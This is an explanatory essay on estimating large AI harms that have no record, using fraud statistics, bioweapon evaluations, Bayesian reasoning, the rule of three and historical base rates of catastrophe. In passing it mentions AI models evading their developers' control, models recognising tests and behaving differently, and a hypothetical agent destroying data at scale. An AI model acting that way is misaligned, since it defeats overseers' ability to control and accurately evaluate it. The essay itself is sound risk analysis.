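# Large-scale AI harms that do not appear in existing data, and how analysts anticipate them

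## Capabilities, applications and the record of past harm

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) every day to defraud people by writing messages and imitating voices, and some of the victims report their losses. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be vastly worse, but none has been recorded. Comparing the two dangers by counting past cases therefore gives a large number for fraud and zero for the pandemic.

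The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to produce thousands of differently worded conversations, and fake videos in which celebrities or chief executives endorse the scheme. Victims also reported over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. This was the first edition of the report with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so it is too early to identify a trend.

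No AI-assisted pandemic has occurred, so the evidence consists of test results and concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that AI systems can give detailed information relevant to making biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The closest thing to a real case came in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026) puts the number of cases at five in *Anthropic report*. Nobody has recorded any harm from these cases of possible misuse.

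### From capability to harm

A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An *application* is an actor's use of a capability for a particular purpose. For example, imitating a person's voice is a capability, and one application is phoning a grandmother in her grandson's voice to ask for bail money. The harm is the money she loses. Dubbing a film is another application of the same capability. Similarly, advice on fixing a failed biology experiment is equally useful to a vaccine researcher and to someone who wants to make people ill.

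*The record* is all observed data on harm, such as incident databases, loss statistics and death tolls. It is narrow, and excludes laboratory tests and expert estimates. The five Claude cases, for example, are evidence about what people attempt, but they add nothing to any count of losses or deaths.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", so a model with a higher score on a biology test is not necessarily more dangerous. A risk has two parts, the probability of a harm and its size, and a capability test measures neither. For the harm to happen, someone has to want it, get the system to cooperate, obtain whatever money, equipment or materials the plan needs, do the parts that the AI cannot do, and get past the target's defences. A change in any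 of these changes the risk, even if the capability stays the same. For example, if banks held large transfers for a day, fraud losses would probably fall even though voice clones were just as convincing.

How advanced an AI capability is can be a poor guide to the harm it causes. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that models outscored expert virologists on a written test, but that in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, those who could use AI did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Friendly small talk is among the easiest things for a language model to produce, yet it is part of the investment scams that make up most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. AI-related ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) sounds more alarming but accounts for 16 complaints and no reported losses.

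Capability still matters. Jackson and colleagues list several ways a more capable system can raise the risk from cyberattacks: each step of an attack becomes more likely to succeed, attackers can make more attempts in the same time, less skilled people can take part, and complicated operations become easier to coordinate. How much each of these matters varies by type of attack, so the same improvement in a model could greatly increase the risk from one application and barely affect another.

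### What counts as very large

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, offers a legal marker for "very large harm". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
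- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did at least one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people could already find in much the same form in a textbook or another source that is not a general-purpose AI model.

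The definition covers only harm from a "single incident". AI-related fraud in the FBI's data comes close to $1 billion for the year, but that total is spread over more than 22,000 complaints, with an average loss of about $40,000. Such fraud could grow tenfold in the same pattern and still not meet the definition, while a single release of a dangerous pathogen could meet it in a week. The law is about sudden, concentrated disasters, and the record of past harm has the least evidence about that kind.

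The legal threshold of fifty casualties is only the lower end of the range. Events at the upper end, such as a severe pandemic, kill millions of people. Five million deaths is 100,000 times the threshold, so two analysts who both speak of "catastrophe" may have very different events in mind.

Some of the concern is about systems more powerful than any in the record. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled roughly this kind of technology, which changes how an economy turns inputs into outputs and may also cause damage of varying size. In their model, the best policy depends on thresholds of damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) asks how anyone would estimate that damage before it happens. Very large harm does not require transformative AI. For example,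 a system that helped one small group release a pathogen could otherwise have an unremarkable effect on the economy.

### Three kinds of evidence

Jackson and colleagues sort the data that an analyst can use into historical, experimental and expert evidence.

Historical evidence consists of records of past harm. Its strength is that the offenders, victims and losses are all real. But people report selectively, and a report often establishes that an incident happened without giving much detail on what the AI contributed. Even fraud, which is well documented, has these problems. Bengio and colleagues found many individual incidents, including executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, but little systematic data on how frequent or severe such crimes are. Some victims are too embarrassed to come forward. As a result, it is hard to tell how much AI has increased the total amount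 of fraud, as opposed to changing how criminals commit it. There are no direct historical cases of an AI-assisted pandemic.

Experimental evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), simulated attacks and trials with volunteers. Researchers can gather it before anyone gets hurt, which makes it the main source on biological risk. It shows that an ability exists under test conditions, but not how often anyone would use that ability or what would follow. Test results can also be hard to interpret because models reach the top of the scale, some can tell a test from real use, and developers can tune a model to do well. In biology, Bengio and colleagues explain, a realistic study of weapons development might break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria,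 and someone must then judge how much success at these tasks reveals about the ability to develop a weapon.

Analysts can ask experts for probabilities, ideally in structured sessions with an experienced facilitator. This method covers any event that a person can describe, including one that has never happened, and industries such as nuclear power have used it for a long time. It is slow and costly, and experts have the same mental biases as other people. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts also struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. If an expert thinks a pandemic is more likely after reading a benchmark result, the new estimate reflects that result and the expert's interpretation of it, so it would be a mistake to count the benchmark and the estimate as independent evidence.

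The three kinds of evidence cover different parts of the problem. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to combine them, but consider how to do so in a principled way an open question. The evidence on fraud is mostly historical, while the evidence on the pandemic comes from experiments and expert judgment, and it takes many inferences to get from test results to outcomes. Governments have to decide what to do in the meantime, a predicament Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

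### Observed, imagined and not yet imagined

Future harms differ from one another even when none has been recorded. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has yet imagined. This division is useful even without the formal model they build on it.

AI-assisted fraud is an observed event. People have described an AI-assisted pandemic in some detail, but it has not happened, so it is an imagined event. Nobody can give an example of an unimagined event, because describing it would make it an imagined one. The paper opens with science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the car. Plenty of people could have foreseen a machine that replaced the horse, but it was harder to foresee what a city full of cars would be like. The effects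 of new AI capabilities may well be harder to foresee than the capabilities themselves.

An event moves from unimagined to imagined when someone thinks of it, and to observed if it then happens. Insurers in the United States already do some of this imagining regularly, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. One exercise asked them to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday. No such attack had taken place in any city, but the scenario was specific enough for underwriters to put a figure on the losses.

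Carpenter and colleagues assume that events move in one direction only, so that nobody forgets what they have once seen or imagined. This assumption is convenient for a model, but it overestimates how well institutions remember, since they lose files and staff.

### Risk, uncertainty and the worst case so far

A second distinction concerns how much an analyst knows about the events on the list. With ordinary, known risk, the analyst can name the possible events and estimate their probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is, can detect it with laboratory tests, and can count cases among patients who took a given dose. They do not know at first how often the drug causes it, but they can estimate this by observing enough patients.

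In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. The AI-assisted pandemic seems to be a case of this *Knightian uncertainty*. Experts will always give some odds if pressed, but nothing in the record so far would reveal a poor estimate. A doctor's estimate of the risk of liver damage, by comparison, can be checked against the next thousand patients.

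*Radical uncertainty*, a term that Carpenter and colleagues take from John Kay and Mervyn King, is worse still, because the list of possible events is itself incomplete. Suppose an analyst considers four kinds of AI catastrophe that the paper mentions: disrupted transport and other infrastructure, a compromised energy system, a new pathogen and military escalation. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each has a 1% chance over ten years, and ignore the chance that two happen together. The four add up to 4%, so the analyst may want to report a 96% chance that no catastrophe occurs. But that 96% includes the chance of a catastrophe that is not on the list, and the analyst has no way to tell how large that chance is.

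Carpenter and colleagues warn against treating the worst past event as the worst possible one, a mistake they call the *Lucretius problem*, using a term from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Analysts who distrust imagined events might make this mistake by planning only for the worst event on record. A company would make it by treating the largest recorded AI-assisted fraud as the most it could ever lose. Every record-breaking disaster was worse than any before it, so this rule would have failed each time. The largest losses may also keep growing over time, or events just short of the worst may become more common, and a fixed ceiling taken from past data allows for neither.

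The worst AI harm so far does not limit how severe the next one could be, but analysts cannot infer from this how likely a more severe harm is. The first point would be true whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic were one in a hundred or one in ten million.

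## What an empty record can and cannot show

People who doubt that AI will help anyone start a pandemic can reasonably point out that nobody has yet used AI to start one, since most things that have had many chances to happen and never did are unlikely. This argument depends on four premises that people rarely state: that a real danger would have caused an event by now, that somebody would have recorded the event as an AI harm, that next year's danger will be much like last year's, and that the events on record show how bad such events can get. Unrecorded harm is a large, separate problem, so we assume for now that no event would have escaped notice.

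### How much weight silence deserves

Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, to calculate how much an empty record should lower their estimate of danger. Suppose an analyst believes that 20 of 100 new AI applications are dangerous and the rest harmless, but does not know which are which. If each dangerous one had a 50% chance of causing a recorded disaster by now, ten of the 20 would have done so. That leaves 90 applications with an empty record, ten of them dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous has fallen from 20% to about 11%.

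Now suppose each dangerous application had only a 5% chance of causing a disaster so far. On average, one of the 20 would have caused one. Of the 99 applications that remain, 19 are dangerous, so the probability of danger falls only from 20% to about 19%, even though the record is just as empty as before. In general, if p is the prior probability of danger and q is the chance that a real danger would have caused a recorded event by now, the probability of danger after an empty record is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

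An empty record is evidence against a harm whenever q is above zero, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong. The evidence can also be strong. If q were 95%, the analyst's 20% would fall to about 1%. Or suppose someone claims that one chatbot conversation in a million ends in a fatal poisoning because of bad advice. A billion conversations would then have led to about 1,000 deaths, and a record with none would nearly rule out the claim. Anyone who argues from an empty record should give an estimate of q, since most disagreements about what such a record shows are disagreements about q.

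The 20% in the example is the chance that the danger exists, which is different from the chance of a disaster in a given year if it does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk "speculative" if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero but more observation could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor also count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning a disaster caused by an advanced AI acting against the intent of its developer or user. Waiting to see whether a disaster happens also provides evidence, but slowly when q is small.

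### The rule of three

To estimate q, an analyst needs a *hazard rate*, the expected number of harmful events of a given kind per year, and a measure of *exposure*, how much opportunity the harm has had to occur. The simplest model assumes that events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If T years have passed without an event, 3/T is therefore the 95% upper bound on λ, because any higher rate would have given less than a 5% chance of seeing no events. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

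Thirty years without an event give an upper bound of 0.1 events per year, or one per decade. This bound is not an estimate of the rate, since the same record is compatible with both one event per decade and one per million years. An analyst who starts by treating all rates as equally plausible would end up 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/T, where T is the number of years observed. An analyst with good reasons to expect a low rate would end up with a lower figure, but it would come mostly from those reasons rather than from the record.

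The record for AI-assisted pandemics is short. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives about four years without one and an upper bound of 0.75 per year, or three pandemics every four years. Counting from mid-2025, around when developers began to say that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, gives about a year and a half and raises the bound to two per year. Nobody thinks the hazard is anywhere near that high, but the empty record adds almost nothing to the reasons for believing it is lower, such as how rarely anyone has tried and how hard the laboratory work is.

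### Twenty-four successful flights

The Space Shuttle is a well-known case of people reading too much into a clean record. It flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. Working engineers estimated about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers estimated about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

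The rule of three works for separate trials as well as for years, and 24 successes give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/24, or 1 in 8. (The exact figure is 11.7%, because the rule is slightly off for small numbers.) Both estimates are far below this, so the flights could not have refuted either. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to rule out the engineers' figure at the same level of confidence, and about 300,000 to establish the managers' figure.

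Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began by giving each side a 50% chance of being right should have put the managers' chance at about 56% after the 24th flight. The loss of the Shuttle on the next flight then shifted the odds heavily towards the engineers, because a loss was 1,000 times as likely on their figure as on the managers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

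The Shuttle had no disasters on record before Challenger, but engineers had found hot-gas damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets after several earlier flights. A seal of this kind failed on Challenger. Feynman objected that NASA took the safe return of a damaged Shuttle as proof that the damage was acceptable. He compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first pull of the trigger.

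### When the hazard is rising

The Shuttle calculation assumes that the 24th flight was about as dangerous as the first. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, because today's systems can do things that those of two years ago could not. If the hazard has been rising, the early years were safe for reasons that no longer apply, so those years should count for less as evidence.

If the hazard doubles every d years and is λ per year today, it was λ/2 per year d years ago, λ/4 per year 2d years ago, and so on. Summed over the whole past, the expected number of events is λ × d/ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. A constant hazard at today's level would produce the same number in d/ln 2 years. An empty record of any length is therefore equivalent to at most d/ln 2 event-free years at today's rate, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on today's hazard no lower than 3 ln 2/d, or about 2.1/d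 per year.

| Hazard doubles every | A long empty record is worth | Upper bound on today's hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14.4 years | 0.2 per year |
| 3 years | 4.3 years | 0.7 per year |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 per year |
| 0.3 years (3.6 months) | 0.43 years (about 5 months) | 7 per year |

The doubling time in the last row comes from a measure of AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50% time horizon" as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every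 196 days, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the horizon was by then doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Nobody has shown that hazard rises with time horizon, and the figure of seven events a year illustrates what would follow if it did. In that case, an empty record, even one going back decades, could not exclude a hazard that would soon be obvious. The formula also implies that the expected number of events in the next doubling period equals the expected number in the entire past. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the next 3.6 months would be expected to bring as many events as all of history so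 far.

Suppose the hazard in the Bayesian example is 0.1 per year today, whether it has been constant or growing. If it had been constant for seven years, the chance of an event by now would be 50%, and an empty record would lower the analyst's estimate from 20% to 11%. If it had been doubling every 3.6 months, the chance would be only 4%, and the estimate would stay above 19%.

METR calculated the published horizons behind the 3.6-month doubling time as if the time a person needs for each task were known exactly, although some of these times rest on a handful of attempts and others on guesswork. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would put the bound of seven a year somewhere between 6.3 and 7.7. The horizons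 themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the formula for the bound uses only the doubling time.

The kind of task matters more. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with answers a computer can check. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment, and agents did worse on them. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them good enough to use. Faisal adds that the human completion times in the new set are mostly estimates, and that there are too few judgment tasks to tell how fast models are improving on them. The investor Ramez Naam argues that real work looks quite different from the benchmark. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*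 that, at an 80% success rate, agents handle research tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

A gap of that size, a little over five doublings or about a year and a half at the benchmark's pace, would not by itself make the argument from silence sound. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, and slower growth would lower the bound. If the abilities relevant to some harm doubled once a year instead of every 3.6 months, and the hazard grew at the same rate, the bound would fall from seven a year to two, which is still far too high to reassure anyone.

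### Steps in series

Another reason to doubt that hazard closely follows capability is that most large harms require someone to succeed at several steps in a row. The chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps, that chance is about 3% if each step succeeds 50% of the time, and 59% if each succeeds 90% of the time. Making each step less than twice as likely to succeed therefore makes overall success about 19 times as likely.

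An observer who counts only completed harms could see very little while the chance of success rises sharply. Suppose a group makes one attempt a year, and each attempt requires five independent steps. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected wait for a completed harm is 32 years. At 70% per step it is about six years, and at 90% it is under two. An observer who concluded from the first few empty years that the steps were too hard would be right about that period, but that conclusion would be badly wrong once the chance of success per step had risen.

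OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents, working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Purely as arithmetic, the chance of completing a project made up of five such tasks, with no human to correct mistakes, would have risen from 0.06% to 2%, because doubling each of five factors multiplies their product by 32. Someone looking only for completed projects would still have seen almost nothing but failure in both months.

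The same multiplication can work in favour of safety. Suppose AI raises four of the steps from 50% to 90% but does nothing for the fifth, which stays at 1% because it takes rare materials or skilled hands. The chain then succeeds 0.7% of the time, up from 0.06%, and it can never exceed 1% however good AI gets at the other four. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such a bottleneck when they say that the best place to stop AI-assisted bioweapons is where people buy and screen materials. The risk of any particular harm therefore depends heavily on whether there is a step that AI does not help with, and whether that step stays hard.

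Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. They usually are not, because a group that is competent at one step is likely to be competent at the others. If half of all groups have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have 10%, the average at each step is 50%, as in the first example. But the average chance of completing all five is about 30%, nearly ten times the 3% from multiplying the averages, and almost all the successes come from the competent half. Groups that can retry a failed step with little effort also do better than the simple product implies. An analyst who splits a harm into many steps, gives each a middling probability and multiplies them can easily get a figure that is much too low.

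### Heavy tails

Often the record contains many small events and no large ones. People may then use the average of past losses to estimate the average of future ones. This works if losses cluster around a typical size, but not if they have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, huge events account for much of the average.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds k times the minimum is k^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the share of the total expected loss that comes from events over k times the minimum is k^(1−α). With α = 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1 million, half of the expected loss comes from events over $1 billion, though only about one event in 2,000 is that large. California's SB 53 also uses $1 billion as its property-damage threshold.

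Suppose 200 events are on record. The chance that none of them exceeds $1 billion is about 90%. The true average loss is $11 million, but records without a billion-dollar event average about half of that. An insurer who set premiums from such a record would probably look prudent and profitable for years. A record would need about 6,000 events to have a 95% chance of including at least one above $1 billion. This is the rule of three again, applied to events instead of years.

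The insurer could do somewhat better by fitting a Pareto curve to the 200 losses and using it to estimate the large ones. But with 200 events, an exponent estimated at 1.1 has a 95% range of roughly 0.95 to 1.25. At 1.25, the average loss is $5 million, and events above $1 billion account for only 18% of the expected total. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, which in practice means that it depends entirely on the maximum loss the insurer assumes. The insurer must also assume that the same process produces both million-dollar and billion-dollar losses.

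Losses from fraud against individuals have a natural limit, because a victim cannot lose much more than they own or can borrow. The FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints are probably a fair guide to the average loss per victim in the next 22,364, as long as the methods stay similar. A pathogen has no such limit, since each infected person can infect others, and chance can determine whether an outbreak ends at ten cases or reaches millions. A long list of small biological incidents would therefore be of little use for estimating the average harm per incident. Nobody has enough data to estimate the tail exponent for AI harms of this kind, so α = 1.1 is also an illustration.

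### The argument from slow adoption

The argument so far assumes that hazard can rise sharply as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot, at least in most of the economy. In their account, a new method affects the world only after someone turns it into a product, people and organisations adopt it, and firms, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. They think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so they call the pace at which methods improve "not directly relevant to the question of impacts".

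"AI as Normal Technology" gives a good deal of evidence for limits on how fast AI spreads. It cites earlier work by the same researchers, which listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. The paper attributes this largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factories had to change their layout and how they organised work before they gained much from it. In August 2024,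 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

AI also tends to reach high-stakes uses last. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but this took over two decades because nobody could let them practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation will not give an AI system important decisions until it has performed reliably on less important ones, so a badly flawed system would fail early, when its failure would do little harm.

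If the hazard from AI rises slowly, harm should become visible gradually. A hazard that starts at one event per century and doubles every five years, as it might if it followed the spread of AI through hospitals or power grids, would take 33 years to reach one event per year. About seven events would be expected along the way, giving society ample warning. If the hazard doubled every 3.6 months instead, it would reach that rate in two years, with 0.4 events expected and a 65% chance of no warning at all.

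Recent evidence gives the argument some further support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the poor results on METR's judgment tasks did not surprise Kapoor. OpenAI found that even inside an AI company, its agents' success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of software. An employer who needs work done properly nearly every time cannot hand over a job to agents with success rates like these.

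### Where slow adoption protects and where it may not

The argument is most convincing for accidents in regulated industries. Institutions slow adoption in medical devices, aviation and bank lending, and a failure in one hospital or on one aircraft usually becomes known before every other operator has installed the same system. An empty record in these industries therefore gives analysts some information, and a growing list of small failures would give them more.

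In these industries, slow adoption gives people time to notice trouble as use spreads, but it also keeps exposure small, so a record without disasters is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone used the system. Suppose 100 hospitals have used an AI system for two years without a disaster. That makes 200 hospital-years, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% per hospital per year. If 6,000 hospitals then adopted the system, a rate just under that bound would mean almost 90 disasters a year.

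Deliberate misuse is different because it does not need wide adoption. A hospital system has to work for thousands of cautious buyers, but an attacker has no regulator or procurement department to satisfy and may need to succeed only once. Unreliability also matters less when an attacker can easily try again. A scammer whose messages fail 99 times out of 100 can send more. Fraud has nevertheless behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, with many separate losses that add up to a visible trend. This suggests that the number of small harms that come before a large one matters more than whether the user is malicious. Very few smaller harms might come before an AI-assisted pandemic. Slow learning still offers some protection there, since a novice needs laboratory skills that can't be learned from a chatbot alone, and unreliability is a greater obstacle to an attacker who gets only a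 few tries.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably help bioterrorists somewhat, but they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that existing defences, such as restricting dangerous materials, will also work against AI-assisted attacks. Their argument is about which defences to build, and it does not show that the hazard would rise slowly if those defences turned out to be weak.

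AI companies' use of their own systems is the clearest case of fast adoption. They can use a new model as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for adoption to be judged by how intensively people use AI, and by this standard it is very fast. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026 to $2,400. At that rate use would double about every six weeks, though this is only one month of data and spending is not the same as useful output. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that models at Anthropic were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. It called these figures very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.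 The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually. They could fairly reply that faster research harms nobody until someone deploys the results, but a company that gives thousands of AI agents access to its own code and computers has already deployed them. If those agents caused serious harm, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories would not have prevented it.

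Adoption that is slow overall can also be sudden in a particular place. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the possibility of a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale when it misbehaves. They regard the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that case. But millions of devices running the same software also count as something close to a single trial, since one faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. A million device-years without a disaster would then be much weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that regulators might be unable to act in time if adoption were fast enough, though when they wrote they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. They leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and its dynamics are different, so their case for gradual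 and visible harm does not extend to it.

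## Using the record of other catastrophes

A driver with a new licence has no accidents on record, but an insurer can still set a premium from how often other new drivers crash. Forecasters can estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event in the same way. They choose a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question, and find its *base rate*, how often those events have occurred. They use the base rate as a first estimate, then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case.

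The method has a good reputation. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that this "outside view" is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of a case. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who note that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate. But people can score forecasts only when the answers arrive reasonably soon, so the method mostly earned this reputation on questions with plenty of similar cases. Similar cases are easy to find for a question about new drivers, but it is less obvious what they would be for an AI catastrophe.

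### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated a base rate for the worst disasters in history. He took Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of these were what he calls *strict catastrophes*, which killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eleven of the seventeen have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

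An earlier draft by Steinhardt, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists all 17 in a table. The 11 since 1500 are six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. The largest is the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity. The threshold is 1% of the population, so it rises as the population grows. It is now about 80 million people, more than the 70 million deaths the table gives for the Second World War. COVID-19 is not on the list. The 2% base rate therefore applies to events far larger than the 50 deaths or injuries in California's legal definition, and it does not cover a disaster that kills, say, 100,000 people.

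Steinhardt also gives a rate of 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, although no event since 1500 has killed that large a share. The rate comes from a curve in which the frequency of events that killed at least 1% of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share killed, so a toll ten times as large should be a tenth as common. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years.

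The curve's rate of 0.2% a year implies about one event since 1500 and a 35% chance of none, so it is not surprising that none occurred. The table lists two earlier events, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (14.9%) and the Black Death in the fourteenth (27.2%). Two events in 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, half the curve's rate, but with so few events a difference of this size means very little.

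The curve is a Pareto distribution with α = 1, which has a very heavy tail. Events that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity would contribute at least as much to expected deaths as those that kill between 1% and 10%, although only the smaller kind has occurred since 1500. This conclusion depends heavily on extrapolating the curve, which is already wrong at the lower end. It predicts an event that kills at least 0.1% of humanity every five years, while the data show one about every 12 years. Steinhardt suggests that smaller events may be missing from the lists, or that the true distribution may be log-normal, which has a thinner tail. If it is log-normal, 0.2% is probably too high.

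He also warns of reporting bias. The rate of every type of catastrophe appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines follow this pattern, although better farming should have made them rarer, so the jumps are probably there because more records survive from later periods. Starting the count in 1500 avoids the worst of this bias, but he suspects that better records also explain much of the cluster between 1850 and 1950. If any events are missing, the 2% figure is too low and the past was more dangerous.

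The present could be safer than the past. No strict catastrophe has begun since 1939, and Steinhardt counts nine famines that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century but only one in the second. He credits better food production, which may last, and a long peace between major powers, which could end. The absence of strict catastrophes could also be luck, since even if the chance of one were 2% a year, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945.

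### What past catastrophes have in common

Every catastrophe that met the strict definition was a war, a famine or an epidemic. Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller. He infers that a new technology should not by itself raise a forecaster's estimate far above the base rate, since none of the many things people have invented has caused a catastrophe of this size.

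This conclusion is reasonable for the typical invention but weaker for exceptional ones. Nuclear weapons do not appear in the data, yet Steinhardt agrees that they make the worst possible war much worse. Technology also contributed to some of the events on the list. Ships carried smallpox to Mexico, and factories armed both sides in the world wars.

His second inference is that forecasters should ask which technologies share properties with the causes of past catastrophes. To find these properties, he added another reference class, the extinction of animal species. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of the mammals in his data died out, compared with about 4% expected at the normal background rate. Humans were probably the main cause in much of the world. Losses ranged from 5% of species in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, to 67% in Australia and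 its neighbouring islands, where they had not.

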